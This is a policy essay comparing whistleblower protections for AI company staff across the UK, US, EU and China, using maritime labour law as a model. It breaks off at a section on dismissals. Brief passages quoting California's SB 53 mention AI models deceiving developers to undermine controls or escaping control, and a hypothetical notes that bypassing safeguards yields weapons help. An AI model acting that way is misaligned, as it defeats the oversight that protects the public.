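# Protecting AI company insiders who report safety concerns across borders, judged by the record of maritime labour enforcement

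## Seafarers, AI staff and the states that could protect them

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Each country writes its own, mostly for its own workplaces. These laws suit a business that operates within one country better than they suit the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which hire staff in several countries, sell in many more, and may create risks for people who live in none of them. Merchant shipping has had a similar problem for far longer. Crews of many nationalities work on ships under the flags of states that often do little for them. Since 2013 a treaty, the Maritime Labour Convention (MLC), has divided the work of protecting these crews among several governments. The treaty's record is some evidence about how AI staff might gain protection across borders.

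### A researcher in London

Suppose a researcher in London works for the British subsidiary of a Californian frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. While testing a model before release, the researcher finds that anyone who gets past its safeguards can get very effective help in making a biological weapon. Managers in California still release the model worldwide. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by legal researchers at LawAI, uses a slightly different version of this danger to show that a company can create a grave risk without breaking any law. The researcher is an AI insider, a term that covers current and former employees, contractors and outside evaluators who know non-public facts about an AI company's systems or conduct.

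Someone has to receive the researcher's report, act on it and protect the researcher afterwards. In a purely domestic case one government can do all three, but here the jobs are divided among several. The United Kingdom can protect the researcher's employment, because the job is in London, but it does not govern what the parent company decides in California. American authorities have jurisdiction over the parent, but their employment laws may not cover someone on a British contract. The European Union can act against a model on its own market, and in late November 2025 it opened an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its AI Act, according to Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers*. However, it cannot order a London employer to reinstate anyone. Most of the people whom such a weapon might kill live under governments with no authority over any of the parties.

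The researcher is hypothetical, but some real people are in nearly the same position. In November 2026, some researchers in Britain at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is Californian, protested against a contract clause that bars them for life from disparaging the company. They feared it could silence warnings about AI risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said it would drop post-employment restrictions for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

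### What a whistleblower law does

A whistleblower law defines which reports it protects and who may receive them, and it provides a remedy for workers whose employers punish them anyway. A report that meets the conditions is a protected disclosure. Any punishment for making one is a reprisal, whether dismissal, loss of shares, a lawsuit or exclusion from future jobs. Since the researcher works in London, this section uses the British rules as its example. They are set out in the *Employment Rights Act 1996* and apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Ministers may change them, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's consultation on reform, *Whistleblowing* (2026), runs until 8 January 2027.

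For AI, the subject of the report matters most. Many laws protect only people who report a breach of law, which was the obstacle for the 2024 complaints from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks those staff feared "weren't illegal yet". British law is wider. A worker may report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, a danger to the health or safety of any individual, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a failure and that reporting it serves the public interest. The failure may happen in the United Kingdom or abroad, and any country's law may apply to it. On this wording, the London researcher's discovery looks eligible even if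 every victim would be a foreigner. The requirement that health or safety is "likely" to be endangered could still cause trouble, because the people who discover the worst AI risks often think them improbable. But the Act requires only that danger be likely, and a small chance of a very large harm can reasonably count as a danger. A worker who commits an offence by disclosing the information, for instance by breaching a secrecy statute, loses the protection.

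The law must also define whom it covers. The British definition of a worker includes agency staff and some contractors as well as ordinary employees, which is useful in an industry that outsources much of its testing. It is less suited to people employed by a separate evaluation firm, because the company with a motive to retaliate may be the AI developer rather than their employer. Job applicants are mostly excluded. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* the Court of Appeal declined to extend protection to them beyond the National Health Service, as the whistleblowing charity Protect reports, so a worker rejected by a prospective employer for having once spoken up has little recourse. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that safety researchers and red-teamers (staff who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) raise concerns every day, and that an employer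 may argue they were merely doing their job. It recommends writing protection for such "duty speech" into the statute.

Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three levels: the employer, a governmental body such as the sector's regulator, and the public, often through the press. British law sets stricter conditions at each level. To tell the employer, a worker needs only the reasonable beliefs already described. To tell a regulator, the worker must choose a "prescribed person", a body that ministers have approved for that subject, and must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The government's *Whistleblowing* list of prescribed people and bodies leaves it to the worker to pick the right one. To tell anyone else, the worker must also not be seeking personal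 gain and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have already reported to the employer or a prescribed person, have grounds to fear a reprisal, or, where no prescribed person exists for the subject, have grounds to fear that someone will hide or destroy the evidence. The Act waives this last requirement, but not the others, for an exceptionally serious failure.

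If the London researcher reports to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento, the report must pass the stricter tests in British law unless ministers have listed that regulator. A tribunal judging whether the report was reasonable has to consider who received it, and a public authority ought to look better than a newspaper, but the researcher would risk their career by relying on that. The OECD's entry on the *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the United Kingdom's national body for advanced AI safety research and model evaluation, but a worker who reports to the institute gets the easier test only if the list covers it for the subject in question. Adding a body to the list is simple. Ministers laid an instrument before Parliament on 1 May 2026 to add the regulator of private security firms, and the Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection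 for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) announced the change on the day it took effect.

According to LawAI, a worker who suffers a reprisal can usually sue the employer or complain to an agency, and ask for money or the old job back. British law also voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the term survives, so a lifelong ban on disparagement can still cover criticism that isn't a protected disclosure. A claim is also useful only against a company the court has power over. A British tribunal can deal with the London subsidiary if it dismisses the researcher, but may find that it has no power over the parent in California if the parent cancels the researcher's shares.

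Almost all of this concerns the person who reports rather than the danger they report. The government study *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* lists, among the original aims of the British law, a change of culture in which disclosures lead employers and others to act. But the whistleblowing provisions do not require the recipient to investigate. Under the MLC, by contrast, an officer in port who receives a seafarer's complaint must at least make an initial investigation.

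### Who has power over a ship

Some 1.9 million seafarers carry more than 90 per cent of world trade, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) article *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* (2025). One of them might be an engineer who lives in Manila, found the job through an agency there, and works for a Greek company on a Panama-flagged ship now in an Australian harbour. Four governments have some claim to be involved. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, set out their duties in the *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006*.

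The flag state is the country where the owner has registered the ship, in this case Panama. Its law governs life on board wherever the ship sails. It must inspect and certify working and living conditions, and penalise anyone who victimises a seafarer for complaining. The shipowner therefore chooses which state has the main responsibility. Panama runs an open registry, which accepts owners from any country in return for fees. Critics call it a flag of convenience. IHRB considers flag states the weakest link in enforcement.

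The port state is the country whose harbour the ship is visiting, here Australia. It may inspect a foreign ship and, if it finds serious breaches, detain it until the owner has fixed them or the inspector has accepted a plan to fix them. The labour-supply state, here the Philippines, is where seafarers live and where agencies recruit them. It must supervise those agencies and shares responsibility for its residents' social security. The Convention gives no separate role to Greece, the owner's home country.

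The Convention also covers two private parties. The shipowner is the owner, or whichever manager, agent or charterer has taken over responsibility for operating the ship, and remains responsible even when others carry out some of the duties. A recruitment and placement service is any person or firm that finds seafarers for shipowners. It may not charge seafarers for a job or keep lists meant to stop them from getting one. Agencies often charge them anyway. In a 2024 survey by IHRB and the company Turtle, 31 per cent of seafarers said someone had asked them for a recruitment fee. Three quarters of those asked paid it, and only one in five told the authorities.

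A recent Australian case illustrates these roles. In June 2025 a seafarer on the *Seacon Yokohama* complained of unpaid wages and too little rest. According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's (AMSA) *Maritime Labour Convention Annual Report 2025*, inspectors found that company records showed full wages, but the crew's bank statements showed much less. A crewing agent had taken unauthorised deductions and issued false bank documents, and some of the crew had paid unlawful fees to get their jobs. AMSA detained the ship. It could act without catching the agent, who may have been in another country, because the ship was in its hands and the shipowner was responsible for the crew's conditions, whoever had caused the harm.

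The ILO's member states adopted the Convention on 23 February 2006, and it came into force on 20 August 2013. It merged around seventy earlier instruments, and governments, shipowners and seafarers negotiated it together, as the shipowners' association ICS (2026) recalled in a joint anniversary statement with the ILO and the seafarers' unions. The Convention was meant to secure decent work for crews and to stop bad employers from undercutting good ones. The ILO and the International Maritime Organization stress the second purpose in a statement in Lokmat Times' *Maritime Labour Convention at 20* (2026), and it helps to explain why shipowners supported a treaty that regulates them.

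AMSA counts 112 states that have ratified the Convention. They register more than 96 per cent of the world fleet by gross tonnage, according to the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, and include the main labour-supplying countries, according to the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika. Ratifying states must treat ships from non-ratifying states no more favourably than other ships, so an owner gains little in their ports by registering a ship in a state that has not ratified. But the 96 per cent figure measures only ratification, and Lloyd's List (2026), a shipping newspaper, marked the Convention's twentieth anniversary by pointing to major states that have not ratified and to uneven enforcement among those that have. The Convention also excludes fishing vessels and warships, and it does not settle which country's courts should hear a seafarer's case.

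### The roles compared

The table pairs the roles around an AI company with their nearest maritime equivalents. A market state is a country where an AI company sells its service, even if it has no staff there.

| Role around an AI company | Nearest role at sea | In the London case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Flag state | The United States, for the parent | A flag state's law also governs the workplace; the law of the place of incorporation need not |
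| Workplace | The ship, under the flag state's law | The United Kingdom | An office stays in one country and under that country's employment law |
| Market | Port state | The United Kingdom, the European Union and every other place of sale | The service arrives without anything an inspector can board or hold |
| Recruiter | Recruitment and placement service, under the labour-supply state | A staffing agency, if the company used one | No treaty makes the recruit's home country supervise AI recruiters |
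| Developer | Shipowner | The Californian parent and its London subsidiary | No treaty names one company as answerable for everything |

Three of the maritime roles have no exact counterpart in AI. A flag state combines powers that, for an AI company, are divided between the state where it is incorporated and the state where its staff work. This division partly helps the London researcher. A shipowner who changes flag changes the law that covers the whole crew, but if a Californian parent company reincorporated elsewhere, the researcher would still be under British employment law. The drawback is that the government best placed to protect the researcher is not the one with the most power over the model. A port state has a ship in its harbour, while a market state has customers, perhaps a local office, and the power to forbid sales. The labour-supply state is the hardest to match. The Philippines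 has a duty under the Convention because Filipino crews are recruited through agencies in Manila. If the researcher had moved to London from India, no comparable treaty would give the Indian government a role.

Two differences limit what the maritime record can teach about AI. First, seafarers mostly complain about their own treatment. Of the 289 concerns in the complaints that AMSA received in 2025, 167 were about conditions of employment such as wages, hours and contracts, and most of the others were about food, accommodation, medical care and safety on board. An inspector can often settle such matters by checking a bank statement or looking in the galley. An AI insider may be reporting a danger to strangers that has not yet happened and that experts dispute, and success in recovering wages is weak evidence that the same system could handle such a report. Second, an inspector's power depends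 on the ship entering a port, which it must eventually do. Even AMSA can do little about a ship that is elsewhere. Of the 169 complaints it received in 2025, 26 came from outside Australia's zone, and when a ship is not bound for an Australian port, AMSA passes the complaint to the flag state or the next port. An AI model can serve users in a country for years without its developer putting anything there that an official could detain.

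## What the law now gives an AI insider in different countries

No treaty gives AI insiders what the MLC gives seafarers, so they depend on the law of the place where they work. These laws differ in whom they cover, which concerns people may report, who may receive the report and how sure the insider must be. Most barely address a worker in one country who reports a company in another, and courts have had to decide those cases.

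### California

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry, forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting a suspected breach of federal, state or local law. Employees may report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to the press. According to the text on FindLaw, they need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach, and they are protected even if reporting breaches is part of their job.

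The section doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. It also doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, which an AI insider's evidence will often contain. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from civil and criminal liability to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who warns the government about a lawful but dangerous model can't rely on this immunity.

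LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section also leaves out independent contractors, whom frontier developers often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Agency staff have a better claim, because the section's definition of an employer includes any "client employer", meaning a business that obtains its workers through a labour contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note for employers, advises AI developers to make sure their contractors also comply with the law, citing California's broad definition of an employee and its rules on joint employers.

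On 1 January 2026 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, began protecting some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders often don't know how much computing a company has used. In January LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as developers above the threshold. By July the evaluation organisation METR was also naming Google and Anthropic among the companies under the law. Staff at a smaller developer may not know whether their employer has crossed the threshold.

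Only a "covered employee" gets the new protection, and that means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in injury or loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
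- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and raises catastrophic risk

LawAI expects that a court may have to decide how many people this covers. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only a few members of the safety team.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities put the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The section does not repeat the older law's clause about job duties, although everyone it covers deals with risk as part of their job.

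Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will play a real part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing over a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already public in similar form and lawful activity of the federal government.

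SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can cover a risk that is foreseeable and material but improbable. In that respect it suits AI better than British law, which requires that harm be "likely". In other respects the definition is very narrow. LawAI notes that it excludes a cyberattack that a model commits on a human's instructions, however large the attack, and that hundreds of deaths may not count if they happen separately. Gantt, a law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. That is a danger to public health, but probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

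The bill originally protected more people. In an earlier analysis, a committee of the California State Assembly described protections for contractors as well as employees, and early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The Assembly warned in a later analysis that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions, because recent amendments had been printed only at the end of the previous week. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported early drafts, told the Public Press they were unhappy with the result. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower protection, saying that if too many people had it, more of them might use it unfairly against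 the companies, which also had trade secrets to protect. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

The criticism about who is covered is sound. An engineer outside the safety team, or a contractor, may be the first to notice a dangerous result, and limiting who can receive reports, as the law already does, could have addressed the concern about trade secrets. But the law lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the Public Press goes too far when it reports that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Three of the four critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that list determines who may report. Not every revision narrowed the bill, either. An earlier draft described by LawAI set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final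 number.

Employees outside the safety team can still rely on section 1102.5, and SB 53 has made it more useful by creating new duties whose breach they can report. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and METR points out that the framework's commitments are legally binding. Any employee may report the company for releasing a model with a capability it had promised not to release, or for making a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk. Employees have less to report if their company's framework makes few commitments.

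The people who receive a report may have little power to act on it. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

LawAI reads the Labor Code as applying only to employees whose contracts are under California law, while METR describes the protected group as California-based employees. The result is the same for most staff, but it could differ for someone a company hires in San Francisco and later moves to its Zurich office.

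Two other states have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this general law also covers contractors and danger to even a single person. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same narrow group of employees as California's law, but also lets them report to the state's emergency management agency. It also amends the general Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosure of violations of SB 315. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, and METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press.

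### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal law for whistleblowers in private companies, only separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food and securities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add one for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S.1792 with co-sponsors from both parties, and H.R.3460 is its counterpart in the House. A year later, the tracking service BillTrack50 showed no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

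As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that works with AI, whatever its size. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of the following:

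- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Gantt's employee with evidence about chatbots and psychosis would have a much better chance of protection under this bill than under SB 53, because this bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit the harm to a list of causes.

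The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has drawn the most serious criticism. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The bill borrows "substantial and specific danger" from the law for federal employees, which requires a worker to show only the danger. Under the bill, a worker would also have to show that the company's response was inadequate, and an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill also protects a worker who "reasonably believes" the conduct reported is such a failure, so a worker who was wrong about the response could still win. The phrase causes more trouble for people who report early. A tester who tells a manager about a danger the day after finding it is not reporting a failure to respond, because the company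 has had no time to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first warning, which is the one a safety-minded company would most want to hear. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, and the bill seems to lose nothing without it.

The limit to federal law matters because the states have written most of the AI-specific rules. The federal bill would not protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also involved a substantial danger or a security lapse. Without either, section 1102.5 would still protect employees in California, but neither law would protect an independent contractor, because the state law excludes contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and reports made to state regulators.

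The bill would also leave outside evaluators unprotected against the developer they evaluate. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, but evaluation organisations often test a model before release under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so it does not employ their researchers. These researchers are well placed to notice that a developer has published only its favourable results or misled a regulator. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress has closed a similar gap before. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who report fraud at listed companies, the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014)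 the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

The federal government could also override state protections. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft that would override such laws for three years. If an override covered SB 53's whistleblower provisions while the federal whistleblower bill stayed in committee, Californian staff who reported a danger that broke no law would lose their only specific statutory protection.

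### The European Union

Directive 2019/1937, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers many more people than the American laws. Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, subcontractors and suppliers, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. By that list, the directive protects outside evaluators who work under contract. SB 53 does not protect them, and the federal bill would do so only if the developer itself pays them.

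Under the Directive, a worker may go first to the employer or to a public authority, and needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The authority must follow up and answer within three months, or six in complicated cases. If it doesn't, or if its action is inadequate, the worker may go to the press and remain protected. The worker may also go straight to the press if the public is in imminent danger, or if there is good reason to expect reprisals or collusion from the authority. A report may include a trade secret if disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach and serves the public interest. The Directive doesn't cover national security matters.

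Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Kinstellar. Before then, people who reported on AI had to fit their concern under a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. Now an employee may report, for example, that a developer has left one of the most capable models without the adequate cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about a model that a company uses only internally. This uncertainty matters because a developer may use a model in-house well before selling it.

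The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, has not obviously changed any of this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main effects as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds various clarifications and simplifications. None of these changes postpones Article 87. The later deadlines do indirectly delay some protection, because the Directive protects reports of breaches, and a company cannot breach a duty that has not yet begun. Most duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since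 August 2025, so frontier AI staff lose little protection from the delay.

Member states have been slower than the EU institutions. All of them had passed laws to implement the Directive by July 2025, but a 2024 European Commission report had found several of those laws deficient in the breaches they covered and in their protection against reprisals. Koivula and Koch, writing before Article 87 took effect, reported that member states had not yet added AI Act breaches to these laws and that Ireland had not named a body to receive reports about AI. Member states are also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the AI Act itself. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for the Act by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. A worker can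 still use a general channel, such as Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, or the AI Office's reporting tool. Koivula and Koch advise going through a national authority, where they expect the protection to be strongest.

The Directive protects people whose working relationship comes under EU law, whatever their citizenship. Koivula and Koch take this to include people who work in the EU on a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere on an EU contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed a part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that, according to METR, commits them not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. In its summary, METR does not mention that this commitment is limited to staff in Europe, but only people whose working relationship comes under EU law can enforce the Directive's protections.

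### The United Kingdom and China

The British rules described in the previous section come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which inserted them into the Employment Rights Act 1996. They are broader than SB 53 because a report can qualify even if no law has been broken, there is no minimum number of deaths, and a worker in any job may make one. They protect job applicants and outside evaluators less than the Directive does, and they have no equivalent of its three-month deadline. The government is consulting on reform but has not yet changed these rules.

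In China, where other leading developers work, the law encourages people to report to the state but gives employees fewer rights. The Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep their details confidential. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 allow users to report a service that breaks them, and the Labour Law provides for fines on employers who retaliate against people who report them. An employee who warns about a lawful but dangerous model has no claim under these measures comparable to the British one. An engineer who took the warning abroad could also face prosecution if officials considered the information a state secret.

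As 高 points out, the AI Act covers foreign providers, so a Chinese developer that sells in Europe must comply with it. An engineer employed by that developer in Hangzhou under a Chinese contract could report a breach to the AI Office, but the Directive would not protect them.

### Workers in one country, companies in another

American courts have settled much of the question of whether existing federal whistleblower protections apply abroad, mostly against the worker. Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for Latin American subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a Massachusetts company, and said he lost his job for reporting false sales figures. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not cover him. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated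 otherwise. The whistleblower provision contained no such indication, whereas Congress had expressly made another part of the Act apply abroad.

*Liu v. Siemens* (2014) applied the same presumption to the Dodd-Frank Act, a later law on financial markets. Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer for Siemens in China, had reported suspicions that officials in China and North Korea were being bribed. The worker, the employer and the events were all outside the United States. Siemens had shares listed in New York, but the court found this was not enough to bring the case under American law.

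The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause on work abroad, so the same reasoning would probably exclude staff of a Californian developer's foreign subsidiaries. Its definition of an employer as someone "engaged in commerce" is unlikely to bring them under the law, because US courts do not treat general references to commerce as evidence that Congress meant a law to apply abroad. Adding subsidiaries to the bill, as Congress did for Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, would not be enough either, because that would settle only which companies in a group the law covers. Congress would have to state in the bill that it applies abroad. The bill would probably protect an engineer in San Francisco who worked for a foreign developer, because the job would be in the United States.

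Britain's Employment Rights Act also does not state how far its right against unfair dismissal extends abroad, but British courts allow more exceptions. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006) the House of Lords, then the highest court, reasoned that Parliament could not have meant the right to cover everyone in the world, and that it was normally for people working in Great Britain. The court allowed exceptions for staff who travel for work but are based in Britain, and for some expatriates with an unusually strong connection to Britain. One of these expatriates was a security guard whom a British company had employed at a military base on Ascension Island, a British territory. Dismissal for whistleblowing is a form of unfair dismissal, so the same approach applies. A researcher whom a London company sends abroad for a project might keep the protection, but one whom its Californian parent hires locally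 in San Francisco almost certainly would not have it.

All these whistleblower laws tie an AI insider's protection to their job. By contrast, a seafarer who complains in an Australian port doesn't need an Australian contract, because the port state's duty depends on where the ship is.

### Three colleagues and one danger

Suppose the London researcher from the previous section and two fellow testers found that the model could help with biological weapons. One of the other testers works for the Californian parent in San Francisco, and the other works for a subsidiary in Dublin. The company has annual revenue above $500 million and has followed its published framework. No specific rule forbids the release, and managers release the model. All three testers report the danger, and their employers fire them.

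| | San Francisco | London | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 53 | Employment Rights Act 1996 | Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 |
| Who could have reported this | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants and others |
| Safest outside recipient | California Attorney General | A body on the government's list for this subject, if there is one | Protected Disclosures Commissioner |
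| Duty to answer the report | The company must give monthly updates on a report made through its internal channel; SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General | None | Normally within three months |
| After the dismissal | A claim for damages, with legal fees if it succeeds, and a request for an injunction | A tribunal claim for money or the job back | A claim in which the employer must show that the report was not the reason |

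The tester in San Francisco has a good case, since help with a biological weapon is the first item in SB 53's definition and testing for it is part of managing catastrophic risk. Once the tester shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection depends on the job. SB 53 would not cover a product engineer who made the same report, and section 1102.5 would not help either, because the company has broken no law. The engineer would have to argue that the dismissal offended public policy, under a judge-made doctrine whose results LawAI considers hard to predict. An independent contractor's position would be similar or worse. In London or Dublin, the engineer and the tester would have the same rights.

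The London tester relies on the ground of danger to health or safety, and has to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to think harm was likely. The tester could have reported straight to the parent company in California, because British law lets a worker report to another person whose conduct is mainly to blame, under the same easily met conditions that apply to reports to the employer.

In Dublin it is hard to say that the company has broken no law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A tester who reasonably believes that the company has not done enough about this risk can report a suspected breach under the Directive. If the company has done all that the Act requires, the Directive no longer applies, but the Irish statute still does. It goes further than the Directive and, like British law, protects reports of danger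 to anyone's health or safety.

The three might prefer to write one letter to the regulator with the most power over the release. Since August 2026 that has arguably been the AI Office in Brussels, which can examine a model, order corrective measures and have the model withdrawn from the European market. The AI Office is a plausible recipient for the Dublin tester, although a national authority would be safer. The London tester would have to meet the stricter conditions that British law sets for reports to unlisted recipients. The San Francisco tester would have no protection under SB 53, because the AI Office is neither the state Attorney General nor a federal authority.

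## Dismissals, silencing contracts and internal policies at AI companies

Most of the publicly known disputes between AI insiders and their employers have been at OpenAI, the Californian company that makes ChatGPT. Few seem to have reached a court, so the evidence is mostly what each side has told journalists. That evidence is good on OpenAI's contracts, which people could read, but much poorer on dismissals, where the two sides disagree about managers' motives.

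### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the ban existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI's leaders would handle very powerful AI responsibly, and refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at stake at nearly $2 million, which Kokotajlo said was at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. The company also released most former staff from the ban, and Kokotajlo kept the equity without signing. Sayidali and colleagues credit press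 coverage for this, because the law offered little help.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anything back proves little, because the company would never have needed to if the clause had worked and everyone had signed and kept quiet.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They asked AI companies to make four promises:

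- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed

The last promise would be the hardest for a company to make, because employees would decide when the other routes had failed. Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Outsiders therefore could not judge the danger, but the signatories' complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing it.

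In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An SEC rule bars companies from using such agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. Senator Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year, wrote to OpenAI about the agreements. Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five other senators asked what the company was doing to keep its safety commitments. These senators were responding partly to staff who said OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model, a claim the company denied. The SEC does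 not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

### Earlier dismissals

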